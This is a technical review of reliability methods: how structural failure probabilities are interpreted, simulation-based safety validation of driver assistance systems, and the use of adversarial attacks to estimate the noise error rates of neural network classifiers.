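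The two rates also measure different events. A computed failure usually means that one part exceeds one limit, which the building may survive, whereas a collapse destroys all or much of the building. This difference alone could make computed rates higher than collapse rates. The computed median for bridges is also about 150 times the EN 1990 one-year target for ordinary structures, perhaps because researchers tend to analyse bridges that are old or whose safety is in doubt.

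Human error makes the agreement harder to interpret. If errors cause 80% of collapses and the observed rate is half the computed one, failures from chance alone, the only kind the calculation covers, occur at a tenth of the computed rate. The calculation would also leave out most of the failures that happen. Proske suggests that the deviations cancel out. That may be true of the median structure, but it gives little reason to trust the result for any particular one.

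Testing the targets directly would take a lot of data. At a failure probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year, observing 100 failures would require 77 million building-years from buildings designed to the same standard.

### A yardstick, a belief or a frequency

Engineers have used failure probabilities for more than 50 years but still disagree about what the probabilities mean, according to *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2025).

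One view is that pf is a notional probability, used to compare designs. Its supporters can point out that the tails of the distributions are assumed, that the calculation leaves out errors, and that calibration works even if pf has no absolute meaning. If a code's writers assumed more scatter in every load, computed failure probabilities would rise, but the writers could raise the permitted pf to match and engineers would build the same structures. JCSS accepts that this view has many advantages but finds it difficult to maintain. Its targets come from multiplying pf by the cost of failure, and the product is meaningless unless pf has some relation to how often failures happen.

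JCSS therefore treats pf as a Bayesian degree of belief, the best available expression of what engineers know. Individual values may be too high or too low, but they should be right on average over many decisions if the judgements behind them are not systematically optimistic or pessimistic. Critics object that this leaves too much to intuition. JCSS replies that the judgements in its code come from a group of experts, and that older methods with fixed safety factors also rely on judgement, but less openly.

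Beliefs can also change with evidence. Suppose experts think that a type of building is equally likely to have a yearly failure rate of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁴. Their pf is the average, 5 × 10⁻⁵. After 50,000 building-years without a failure, the higher rate has a probability of 0.7%, and pf falls to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. With enough data, the initial belief hardly matters and pf approaches the observed frequency.

The third position is that pf should predict how often structures fail, and that engineers should test it against observed failure frequencies. Proske and Schmid point out that such comparisons are common in other disciplines but often rejected in construction. *Correction of collapse probability of bridges* gives a practical reason for making them: owners add the expected cost of collapse to repair bills and other real costs, so a purely notional pf would distort their budgets. The paper uses collapse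 statistics to correct pf for a bridge's material, type and structural system.

JCSS rejects a frequency interpretation for structural design because it would require a stationary world and far more data. It accepts only a conditional version, in which structures would fail at the computed rate if the assumed distributions were true. The Bayesian interpretation still needs some of the same evidence, because nobody can tell whether expert judgements are right on average without comparing them with outcomes. A consistent ratio of 2 between computed and observed failure rates across many types of structure would suggest bias.

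### When relative comparisons fail

Defenders of notional probabilities argue that comparisons between designs remain valid when the computed probabilities share an error. If every computed pf is ten times too high, the safest design still ranks first, and halving pf still halves the actual failure rate. Köhler and colleagues use a version of this argument when they treat the scatter of β between designs as more robust than its average. The argument works well for two versions of the same beam with the same materials, loads and designers.

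The argument fails when the error differs between the designs. Suppose a roof can carry a snow load 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, and a floor can carry a permanent load 4 standard deviations above its mean. If both loads are modelled as normal, the roof appears 24 times less likely to fail than the floor. If the snow load actually has a Gumbel distribution with the same mean and variance, the roof is 43 times more likely to fail. Comparing steel with timber, or wind load with permanent load, carries the same risk.

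Omitted failures add to pf instead of multiplying it, which causes a different problem. In the human error example, the design with a tenfold lower pf is still safer, but only by 18%. A designer who relied on the ratio would spend far too much on the improvement. The ranking can even reverse if the design with the lower pf is also harder to build correctly.

New types of structure are especially vulnerable, because engineers do not yet know which errors to expect. Proske describes how French engineers built more than 200 cable bridges within a few years of 1830, and how the Basse-Chaîne bridge then collapsed in 1850, killing over 200 people. Several steel box girder bridges collapsed around 1970 after a similar period of enthusiasm for the design. The errors in a pf computed for a new design would differ from those in a pf for a familiar bridge, so a lower pf for the new design would be weak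 evidence that it was safer.

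## Driver assistance, automated vehicles and neural controllers

Car makers have to judge a new driver assistance system before it has any record of failures on the road. In *Application of structural reliability methods for the safety assessment of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Most, Rasch and colleagues start from the finding that no test fleet could drive far enough to prove a very low failure probability, so they use simulated traffic and reliability methods from civil engineering and aircraft design. They had to extend the search for design points substantially, because a single traffic situation can contain several separate failure regions.

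### From a traffic scenario to a limit state function

Engineers begin with a logical scenario, which uses parameters to describe a type of traffic situation, such as another car cutting in. The parameters are the random inputs x, and their distributions come from traffic recordings. Each draw of x fixes every speed, distance and timing, so a computer can simulate the encounter. In a software-in-the-loop simulation, the car's real control code receives inputs from sensor models and brakes and steers a virtual car. As in the earlier driving example, g is the smallest time to collision minus a chosen limit.

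For example, suppose the car ahead changes lane and reveals the end of a traffic jam. The gap to the jam is then normal with mean 60 metres and standard deviation 10, and the closing speed is normal with mean 15 metres per second and standard deviation 4. If failure means a time to collision of 1.5 seconds or less at that moment, before any braking, then g has the same sign as the gap minus 1.5 times the closing speed. This gives β = 3.22 and a failure probability of 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. The design point is a gap of 32 metres and a closing speed of 22 metres per second. Lowering the time-to-collision limit to 0.5 seconds raises β to 5.15 and makes failure about 5,000 times less likely, so a reported pf is hard to interpret without the limit used.

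Traffic parameters depend on each other. In *Scenario-based Validation of Automated Driver Assistance Systems using Reliability Analysis Methods*, Kayatas (2021) describes a Mercedes-Benz procedure that handles their correlations with the Nataf transformation, and so assumes a Gaussian copula. The procedure also replaces a single measure of danger with a combined one to separate safe from unsafe encounters more clearly. In *Reliability Assessment of Complex Vehicle Scenarios with Subset Simulation*, Sharp (2020) instead used a Bayesian network, which specifies the distribution of each parameter given the parameters it depends on. Sharp filled gaps in the driving data with expert assumptions, and warns that the quality of these assumptions limits the results.

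### The jam-end study

Ansys' *Safety Assessment of Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (2022), a case study by several of the engineers who wrote the 2023 paper, analyzes a fuller version of the traffic-jam example. This version has nine continuous inputs, including the speeds of the lead vehicle and the jam, when the lead vehicle pulls out, and how hard it brakes. Three more inputs are discrete: the number of lanes, the lead vehicle's class, and the direction in which it pulls out.

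The engineers fitted a surrogate to 1,000 simulator runs and refined it in the regions that mattered most. The smallest time to collision changed almost monotonically with the continuous inputs, so they expected separate failure regions to come mainly from different combinations of the discrete inputs. They therefore held the discrete inputs fixed, which avoids the steps these inputs create in the surface, and searched the nine continuous dimensions for the nearest failure. They then repeated the search for other combinations, starting each time away from the areas already covered.

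For a limit of 0.5 seconds, the searches found 20 design points. The engineers centred a standard normal density on each point and sampled from the mixture until the estimate reached the required accuracy of 10%. The surrogate was fast enough for them to run plain Monte Carlo as well. The two methods gave close estimates at every limit tested, and the mixture was the most efficient method, especially for small failure probabilities.

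The engineers then sampled with the traffic simulator, centring the samples on the design points found with the surrogate. This took about 5,000 runs, or 6,000 including those for the surrogate. Plain Monte Carlo would have required too much computation. As a check, the engineers used Bucher's adaptive sampling, which needed more runs but gave nearly the same answer. This agreement supports the result, although Ansys notes that the adaptive method can handle only one dominant failure region.

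*Validation of ADAS using Reliability Analysis Methods* (2021), published by Ansys, which sells the software, makes larger claims for the approach. It reports that Mercedes-Benz needed a thousandth as many simulations as with plain Monte Carlo and saved 90% of the time, and that the method can handle failure probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. A thousandfold reduction in runs would cut simulation time by about 99.9%, so the two savings figures probably measure different things.

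### When the simulator disagrees with the surrogate

The real simulator gave a much larger failure probability than the surrogate. Mixture sampling and Monte Carlo agreed closely on the surrogate, but their agreement did not reveal this discrepancy because both methods were sampling the same wrong function. A coefficient of variation of 10% describes only the sampling error.

A small surrogate error near the boundary can cause a large error in pf. Suppose the true β is 3.5 and the smallest time to collision falls by 0.5 seconds for each unit moved towards the design point. If the surrogate overestimates that time by 0.25 seconds near the boundary, it puts β at 4 and pf at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about a seventh of the true value of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. An error of this size might look harmless in an ordinary test of the surrogate's fit, particularly as most test points would lie far from failure.

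Ansys concludes that the final sampling should always use the real simulator. The surrogate can still be used to choose the centres, because the weights correct for a misplaced centre. The engineers tested this by moving the failure boundary during the search but not during the sampling. All the estimates were accurate, but centres on the safe side required more samples and centres inside the failure region required fewer. Centres too deep in the failure region are also inefficient, however.

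A failure region missing from the surrogate can go undetected even when the sampling uses the real simulator. If the control code fails to recognise a class of vehicle at a certain angle, and none of the 1,000 runs included that case, a search on the surrogate will not find it. Some plain runs of the real simulator with enlarged standard deviations would be a precaution that takes little computation. The search can also be run directly on the simulator. *Verifying Safety of Safety Critical Systems With Rare Events via Optimistic Optimization* combines an optimisation algorithm with importance sampling, and on a simulated braking scenario the method needed far less computation than plain Monte Carlo.

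### Finding every dominating point of a network

When the failure condition is a neural network with known weights, an optimiser can prove that it has found every design point the sampler needs. Bai and colleagues do this for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are piecewise linear because each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The method also covers random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees.

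Let s(u) be the model's output in standard normal space, with failure when s(u) ≥ γ, so that g = γ − s. Stated exactly, the dominating points introduced earlier have three properties:

- Every failure lies in the half-space u\*ₖ·u ≥ βₖ² of at least one point u\*ₖ, where βₖ is that point's distance from the origin.
- Each point is the nearest failure to the origin within its own half-space.
- Removing any point from the set would break one of the first two conditions.

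The search finds the points in order of distance. At each step it solves

minimise |u|² subject to s(u) ≥ γ and u\*ₖ·u < βₖ² for every point found so far.

In the earlier example, where the system fails if u₁ reaches 4 or u₂ reaches 5, the first step finds (4, 0) and excludes everything with u₁ ≥ 4. The second finds (0, 5) and excludes everything with u₂ ≥ 5. No failures remain, so the search stops. HL-RF missed the nearer region when it started from the origin.

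The difficulty is the constraint s(u) ≥ γ, which contains the whole network. Bai and colleagues write each ReLU as a set of linear constraints with a switch z that is either 0 or 1. If the unit receives v, which lies between known bounds L and U, its output y satisfies

y ≥ v, y ≥ 0, y ≤ v − L(1 − z), y ≤ Uz.

These constraints force y = v when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. For a random forest, the switches record which side of each split the input falls on. The result is a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers can find its minimum. They can also prove that no solution exists, and the search stops when they do.

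The number of switches grows in proportion to the number of units, but the number of possible settings doubles with each added switch. The number of dominating points also depends on the shape of the failure region. A convex failure region has one, however many flat pieces form its boundary. If the safe region is a regular polygon around the origin, every side needs its own point. A circular safe region around the origin would need infinitely many.

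Bai and colleagues then sample from a mixture with equal weight on each point. The earlier guarantee, that the second moment divided by pf² grows at most polynomially in γ, assumes that the inputs are normal, the model is piecewise linear, the search has found all the dominating points, and the output can exceed any threshold with positive probability. A corollary extends it to mixtures of normal distributions. A random forest cannot strictly meet the last assumption, because it averages finitely many values, so its output has a maximum. The guarantee also doesn't specify the number of draws needed for a particular problem.

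In the largest test, a model classified telescope images, each summarised by ten numbers, as gamma rays or background. Bai and colleagues added normal noise to one correctly classified example and estimated the probability that the model's answer would change. The search found 53 dominating points for a forest of 10 trees and 217 for a network with 40 hidden units. With 50,000 samples, the confidence intervals were narrow at every noise level. In two-dimensional tests, the relative error grew much more slowly than with uniform sampling as failures became rarer, but uniform sampling is a weak baseline.

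### Deep Importance Sampling

Most automated driving systems are too complicated to write as a mixed-integer programme. In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues train a small ReLU network to approximate the real system's failure region and find the dominating points of that network. They then sample around these points and use the real system to check whether each sample is a failure, much as the engineers in the jam-end study did.

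They tested MicronNet, a network that recognises traffic signs in images of 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 1,024 inputs. They trained a second network, with 72 units, on 40,000 examples to predict whether MicronNet would be right, and its predictions were correct 96.5% of the time. They then added independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of correctly classified signs.

They aimed to improve on Deep-PrAE, an earlier method by some of the same authors that estimates an upper bound on the failure probability. An upper bound can show that a system meets its target, but it is a poor way to choose between two classifiers with similar error rates.

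| Method | Estimate, σ = 0.3 | Samples for δ = 10% | Estimate, σ = 0.2 | Samples for δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 90,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 18.2 million |
| Deep Importance Sampling | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 44,000 | 2.04 × 10⁻⁶ | 419,000 |
| Deep-PrAE upper bound | 8.6 × 10⁻³ | 21,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 118,000 |

The upper bound was 10 times too high at the larger noise level and 14 times too high at the smaller one. It needed fewer samples partly because δ is relative to the estimate, which was larger. Deep Importance Sampling's estimates were within about 10% of plain Monte Carlo's at both noise levels, and at σ = 0.2 it used 43 times fewer samples.

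The reference value at σ = 0.2 is less certain than it appears in the table. At a failure probability of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, 18.2 million samples should contain only about 36 failures, which gives a coefficient of variation of 17%, so the agreement to within 2% was partly luck. Reaching a coefficient of variation of 10% would take about 50 million samples, so the true saving may be closer to a factor of 120.

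The sample counts also leave out the preparation. At σ = 0.3, the 40,000 training examples and 44,000 samples together come to nearly as many as plain Monte Carlo needs. The search for dominating points took another 72 hours. If MicronNet classifies an image in a millisecond, 50 million plain samples would take 14 hours. The method makes more sense for a driving simulation that takes ten seconds per run, because 50 million plain runs would take 16 years on one processor.

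Arief and colleagues stopped the search after 100 dominating points, although they believe there are many more. Failures outside the half-spaces of those 100 points can have very large weights, so the efficiency guarantee of Bai and colleagues does not apply. Arief and colleagues accept that their method has a much weaker certificate than Deep-PrAE does.

### Controllers that act over time

None of these studies gives a FORM or SORM estimate for a neural network that steers or brakes a vehicle, so they don't show how accurate one would be. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) credits Hasofer, Lind, Rackwitz and Fiessler with the idea of a most likely failure, but uses heuristic and random searches to find perception errors that make a car crash. It also cites work that applies importance sampling to agents trained by reinforcement learning, and work that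 uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure.

A controller is harder to analyse than a classifier because each command changes the measurements it receives next. The uncertain input is a history of disturbances, like the load history of a vibrating structure. With three noisy measurements taken ten times a second, a 20-second encounter has 600 inputs. The exact search for dominating points would need a piecewise linear model of the vehicle's motion and a copy of the network for each of the 200 time steps. Even a controller with 40 units would require 8,000 switches.

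### Subset simulation of injury risk

Subset simulation avoids the search for design points. In *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025) used it to estimate how often an adaptive cruise control with emergency braking would cause injuries when another car cuts in. They described each cut-in by 15 parameters and fitted mixtures of normal distributions to 12,443 recorded examples. They then sampled only from the component with the highest failure rate, which produced about ten times as many collisions as the component with the next-highest rate.

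Their measure of danger combines two quantities. The brake threat number, BTN, is the share of the car's braking capability that it would have needed to avoid a collision. The collision speed, Δv, is the difference in speed at impact in metres per second. The limit state function is

g = (1 + 26.2) − [min(BTN, 1) + Δv].

Before a collision, g falls as the car needs more of its braking capacity. Once the car collides, g falls further as the impact speed rises, and reaches zero at 26.2 metres per second, where the chance of a critical injury is about 40%. A function that stopped changing at first contact would not guide the simulation towards the most violent crashes.

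Slower crashes can also injure people, so the method uses the samples from every level. The most dangerous 5% of the first 20,000 cut-ins started the second level, and the most dangerous 10% of the 10,000 cut-ins in each later level started the next. The third level therefore represents cut-ins with a total probability of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. After its most dangerous tenth has moved up, the rest represent 0.0045. The method multiplies this probability by the average injury probability of the remaining cut-ins, does the same for every level, and adds the results to get the overall injury risk. The same samples give the risk of both serious and critical injuries.

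Gyllenhammar and colleagues compared subset simulation with 193 million plain Monte Carlo simulations and found that it gave similar injury probabilities with over a thousand times fewer samples. This figure must refer to a single run of subset simulation, because the 36 runs they used to measure its variability took at least 720,000 simulations for their first levels alone.

A design-point search might struggle with this problem. Only about 6% of the first samples in the study gave a meaningful brake threat number. If the median cut-in poses no threat, g is flat there, and a gradient search has no direction to follow. Subset simulation needs only enough dangerous samples to rank, which is why the first level was larger than the others. But it does not list separate failure regions for a reviewer to check, and Breitung's objection that it can miss the most important region still applies.

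The Monte Carlo comparison rules out a serious miss in this case, but the comparison was possible only because Gyllenhammar and colleagues had limited the car's sensing range to 30 metres. With the full range, failures were so rare that the Monte Carlo reference would have needed billions of runs. The method's estimates therefore remain unchecked for the working system, where they matter most.

### From one scenario to a rate on the road

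All these probabilities are conditional on a particular type of encounter. To get a failure rate per kilometre, the analyst multiplies each scenario's pf by how often the scenario occurs and adds the results. If a car meets the end of a traffic jam once every 1,000 kilometres and fails with probability 10⁻⁶ each time, this scenario causes one failure per billion kilometres. Confirming that rate at 95% confidence by driving would take about three billion kilometres without a failure.

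The sum leaves out any scenario that nobody thought to simulate. ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise even when a driving system works as designed, requires evidence about unknown scenarios as well as known ones. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce the test driving needed for this evidence. They found that every approach had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace tests on real roads. Ansys describes the reliability analysis as one of several parts of the validation of Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, which drives itself under limited conditions but can prompt the driver to take over.

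## Adversarial examples as design points of image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input altered just enough to make a classifier get it wrong. Machine-learning researchers study these inputs mainly as a security problem, and have written many programs, called attacks, that look for the smallest alteration that causes an error. If the alterations come from random noise rather than an attacker, the smallest such alteration gives the design point. An attack can therefore be used to find the design point, like the search methods of structural engineers.

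### From distance to error rate

The random input is a correctly classified image x₀ with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ added to each of its d pixel values. The classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest logit. The limit state function g is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses the same quantity with the opposite sign.

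The standard normal coordinates are u = (x − x₀)/σ, so the clean image is the origin. Let r be the distance from the clean image to the nearest misclassified one, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. Then

β = r/σ,

and FORM's estimate of the error rate is Φ(−r/σ).

For example, MNIST images of handwritten digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the adversarial change has length r = 1.2, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.3 in each pixel. Then β is 4, and the FORM estimate is 3.2 errors per 100,000 noisy copies. The adversarial change would be about 0.04 per pixel if it were spread evenly over the image. A typical noise vector has length σ√d = 8.4, seven times that of the adversarial change, but its component in the adversarial direction almost never reaches 1.2.

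This error rate is for a single image. Tit and colleagues point out that the average over many images is much larger, because a few weak images dominate it. If one image in a thousand has a β of 1 and the rest have a β of 4, the average error rate is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, and the weak images account for 83% of it. Plain Monte Carlo can often estimate the average, but not the error rate of a strong image.

### Which point the search projects

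HL-RF and some attacks, including DeepFool and FAB, replace the boundary with its tangent plane and project a point onto that plane. They differ in the point they project. HL-RF always projects the clean image:

next point = x₀ − [g(x) + ∇g·(x₀ − x)] ∇g/|∇g|².

DeepFool, which Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard published in 2016, projects the current point:

next point = x − g(x) ∇g/|∇g|².

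With more than two classes, DeepFool does this for the nearest of the linearised class boundaries. Both methods take the same first step, because the current point is then the clean image. After that, DeepFool takes the shortest route from the current point to the linearised boundary, without correcting towards the boundary point nearest the clean image. It stops at the first misclassified point.

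Suppose that, in standard normal coordinates, the classifier fails when u₂ ≥ 4 − 0.2u₁ − 0.1u₁². Starting from the origin, DeepFool and HL-RF both step first to (0.77, 3.85), which is just inside the failure region. DeepFool stops there, at a distance of 3.92. HL-RF continues through distances of 3.83 and 3.79 to the design point at (1.89, 3.27), which is 3.77 from the origin. With DeepFool's distance, FORM gives a failure probability of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ with the distance to the design point.

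The FAB attack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, combines DeepFool's step with HL-RF's. It projects both the current point and the clean image onto the plane, keeps both projections within the valid range of pixel values, and moves to a weighted average of the two that lies closer to DeepFool's projection of the current point. Whenever it reaches a misclassified image, it steps back towards the clean one and continues, keeping the nearest error found. FAB therefore suits FORM better than DeepFool does. HL-RF's stronger pull towards the origin can make full steps cycle on surfaces that bend away from the origin.

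### Why a weak attack makes FORM optimistic

An attack may miss the nearest misclassified image and find one farther away, which overestimates r. β is then too high and FORM's estimate of the error rate is too low. Averaging over several attacks does not remove this bias, because no attack can underestimate r. The shortest distance that any attack finds is therefore the best estimate to use.

The table assumes a flat boundary with a true β of 4. The attack ends on the boundary, but to one side of the design point. The last column gives the number of draws needed for a coefficient of variation of 10% when the analyst centres the sampling on the point where the attack ends.

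| Attack's distance | FORM estimate | Factor by which FORM is too low | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 450 |
| 2% too long | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 | 950 |
| 5% too long | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 | 2,700 |
| 10% too long | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.9 | 16,000 |
| 20% too long | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 40 | 630,000 |

Overestimating the distance distorts FORM's estimate more as classification errors become rarer. At a true β of 6, a distance 10% too long makes the estimate too low by a factor of 48. Sampling remains unbiased with any of these centres, but an analyst who used the centre in the last row and stopped after 1,000 draws would usually get an estimate that is much too low.

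Errors of this size are plausible. Brau describes the search for the closest adversarial example as a notoriously hard non-convex problem with very irregular constraints, and adds that almost all powerful attacks rely on gradients. Some networks have gradients close to zero around the clean image, so these attacks can miss a nearby adversarial example.

A lower limit on r helps to show how serious the problem could be. If the gradient of g has length at most L near the image, g cannot reach zero within a distance of g(x₀)/L from it. Suppose this gives a lower limit of 0.6, and the best attack finds an error at a distance of 1.32. With σ = 0.3, β is then between 2 and 4.4, and FORM's estimate could range from 0.023 down to 5.4 × 10⁻⁶.

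Bai and colleagues close this gap for small networks with a mixed-integer search that proves which error is nearest. Tit and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-hard, so its computing time can grow very fast with the number of neurons.

### How flat the boundary is

FORM needs a nearly flat boundary as well as the right distance. In 2016 Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard showed that if the boundary's curvature is small enough, random noise causes an error only when it is about √d times as long as the adversarial change. Tit and colleagues cite similar evidence from Franceschi and colleagues (2018).

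The factor √d appears in the flat model because noise of typical length L has σ = L/√d, which gives β = r√d/L. The table applies this formula to three standard image collections.

| Images | Values per image | Error rate when noise is 10 times as long as r | Noise length for a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 0.0026 | 12r |
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | 3,072 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 24r |
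| ImageNet photographs, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | about 10⁻³²⁹ | 167r |

A test with random noise can make a classifier look safe even though it has an adversarial example close to every image. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) confirms this on standard image problems, where even large random noise failed to reveal the networks' weakness. The paper presents this combination of robustness to random noise and vulnerability to small adversarial changes as a fundamental feature of classifiers with high-dimensional inputs.

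In 2019 Nic Ford, Justin Gilmer and colleagues used the flat model in reverse, to predict adversarial distance from errors in noise. If 1% of noisy copies are wrong, β should be 2.33 and the nearest error should lie 2.33σ from the clean image. Attacks found errors at distances fairly close to this prediction. They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a boundary of any shape. It implies that if 1% of noisy copies are wrong, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. For σ = 0.3 that distance is 0.70, whereas a noisy MNIST digit is typically 8.4 from the original. The theorem applies to the noisy copies and does not limit how far the clean image is from an error.

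Direct measurements of curvature are harder to use. In 2018 Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the boundaries near natural images are flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few. But when there are hundreds of directions, even a slight curvature in each can make FORM's estimate badly wrong. In the MNIST example with β = 4, suppose the boundary has a curvature of 0.01 in each of the 783 sideways directions. At a sideways distance equal to r, it has bent away from the image by only 2% of r. Adhikari's many-input formula gives an error rate of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, compared with FORM's 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the boundary bends towards the image instead, the formula gives 0.47.

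Reducing the noise does not make FORM exact either, because it raises β and lowers the curvatures by the same factor, as in the power-grid test. Ford and colleagues' comparison is more reassuring than the curvature measurements because the error rate in noise reflects the combined effect of every direction. But it covered error rates that are easy to observe, not rates of one in a million.

### All the class boundaries at once

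The nearest adversarial example lies in one wrong class, but noise can push an image into any wrong class. A classifier with C classes is therefore a series system with C − 1 boundaries around each image. With 1,000 classes, one boundary at β = 4 contributes 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability, while the other 998 at β = 5 could together contribute up to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. A FORM estimate based only on the nearest error could then be about ten times too low, even if the attack found that error exactly.

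Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, calculate the combined probability. Average-case robustness is their name for the share of noisy copies that keep the same prediction. Let gᵢ be the score of the predicted class minus the score of class i. Their first estimator linearises every gᵢ at the clean image:

βᵢ = gᵢ(x₀) / (σ|∇gᵢ(x₀)|),

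robustness ≈ Φ_{C−1}(β; R).

Here R contains the dot products of the boundaries' unit normals. One minus this robustness is Hohenbichler and Rackwitz's first-order estimate for a series system, which Han and colleagues arrive at through machine learning. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier. Han and colleagues found that the boundaries of real networks are strongly correlated, so multiplying separate probabilities would be wrong. Evaluating Φ_{C−1} usually requires sampling, but in C − 1 dimensions instead of d (9 instead of 3,072 for CIFAR-10) and without running the network.

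FORM linearises g at the design point, whereas this estimator linearises it at the mean, as Cornell did in 1969. It therefore shares the weakness of Cornell's method: the index depends on how the analyst writes g. Suppose there are two classes, the logits differ by 4, and this difference changes by 1 per standard deviation of noise in the steepest direction. With logits, which Han and colleagues use, the index is 4. If g is instead the difference between the two class probabilities, which has the same sign, the index is 27. The probabilities barely change near a confident prediction, so extrapolating from their slope there places the boundary very far away.

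Han and colleagues recognise that a tangent at the clean image may approximate the network poorly for larger perturbations, so their second estimator uses a linear function fitted over the range of the noise. Minimising the mean squared error under normal noise makes the slope of this function equal to the network's average gradient. Averaging smooths out local irregularities, but the function fits best where noisy images usually fall rather than at the boundary where rare errors begin.

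They also give an error bound for quadratic boundaries, which decreases as the noise or the ratio of curvature to slope decreases. The printed bound multiplies these ratios over all the classes, so it would be zero if just one boundary were flat, however curved the others were. It therefore cannot hold in general in that form, although the dependence on noise and curvature makes sense.

The estimators were accurate and efficient on standard networks. Plain Monte Carlo took around 10,000 samples per image to converge on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is enough to estimate error rates around 1% but not rates near 10⁻⁵. The method's main uses, finding vulnerable images and comparing robustness between classes, do not require estimating such low rates.

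### Noise that is not normal

Han and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, their linear formula also holds for other kinds of independent pixel noise when d is large. Whether noise moves an image across a linear boundary depends only on a weighted sum of the noise in all the pixels, which is nearly normally distributed.

The usual conversion to standard normal space can give a worse answer than the linear formula. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a standard deviation of ε/√3. Suppose the boundary is flat in pixel space and lies a distance r = 2.31ε from the image, and all 784 pixels matter equally. The linear formula gives β = √3 · 2.31 = 4 and an error rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is almost exact. Converting each pixel with u = Φ⁻¹((e/ε + 1)/2), where e is the noise in that pixel, puts the design point at a distance of only 2.90. FORM then gives 0.0019, about 60 times too high, because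 the conversion bends the flat boundary slightly in hundreds of directions.

### Sampling around the attack's result

Importance sampling can correct errors in FORM's shape assumption if an attack supplies a good centre for the sampling density. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses attacks to guide the samples towards vulnerable regions. It compares this method with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling, which adjusts its sampling density over several rounds. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack-driven method accurately estimated the reliability of various networks.

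Thales' *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), a software package from the company where Tit did some of this research, offers the same kind of analysis:

1. The user supplies a network, some labelled images, the valid range of pixel values, and the type and scale of the noise.
2. The program searches for the most probable failure point, either with an attack from the Foolbox library or with a Newton search.
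3. It computes the FORM estimate or runs importance sampling, with plain Monte Carlo as an alternative that needs no search.
4. It can repeat the whole estimate, for example ten times, to measure the variance.

The last step detects attacks that end at a different point each time, but not an attack that misses the same nearby error every time.

Tit and Furon acknowledge that the method depends on how effective the attack is and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs. Slight curvature of the boundary in many directions could explain the limit on input size. In the MNIST example with a curvature of 0.01, only about one draw in 16,000 around the exact design point would be an error. The number of pixels alone does not explain the limit, since the number of draws needed for a flat boundary does not depend on d. Tit's thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation*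 (2024), also stresses how hard it is to apply traditional reliability methods to the large, complex inputs of deep learning.

### Moving towards errors in stages

Other methods do not use an attack. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb and colleagues measured robustness by the probability of failure. They treated the network as a black box and estimated this probability with multilevel splitting, a staged method closely related to subset simulation. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (2021), Tit, Furon and Rousset turned a similar procedure into a hypothesis test, which a network passes if its estimated failure probability is below a critical level.

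The 2023 method of Tit and colleagues adds gradients. Let V(u) equal g(u) for correctly classified points and zero for errors, and define

Z(λ) = E[exp(−λV(u))].

Z(0) is 1, and as λ increases, Z(λ) falls towards pf, because in the limit only errors contribute. The sampler follows this fall in stages:

1. Draw N points from the ordinary noise distribution and set λ to zero.
2. Raise λ by an amount that keeps the effective sample size at a chosen fraction of N. Fractions from 0.8 to 0.95 worked well.
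3. Multiply the running estimate by the average of exp(−Δλ·V), where Δλ is the increase.
4. Remove points at random, favouring those with high V, and replace them with copies of the survivors.
5. Move every point T times with a random walk that follows the gradient of the network, then return to step 2.
6. When enough points are errors, multiply the running estimate by their share.

Tit and colleagues first tested a flat boundary with known failure probabilities. At 10⁻⁶, the gradient-based versions were better with few network calls, but the advantage disappeared with more. At 10⁻¹² they remained clearly better, even though each gradient counted as two calls. This test is little help in choosing between staged and design-point sampling, because one gradient locates the design point exactly on a flat boundary. About 540 draws around that point at 10⁻⁶, or 810 at 10⁻¹², then give a coefficient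 of variation of 10%.

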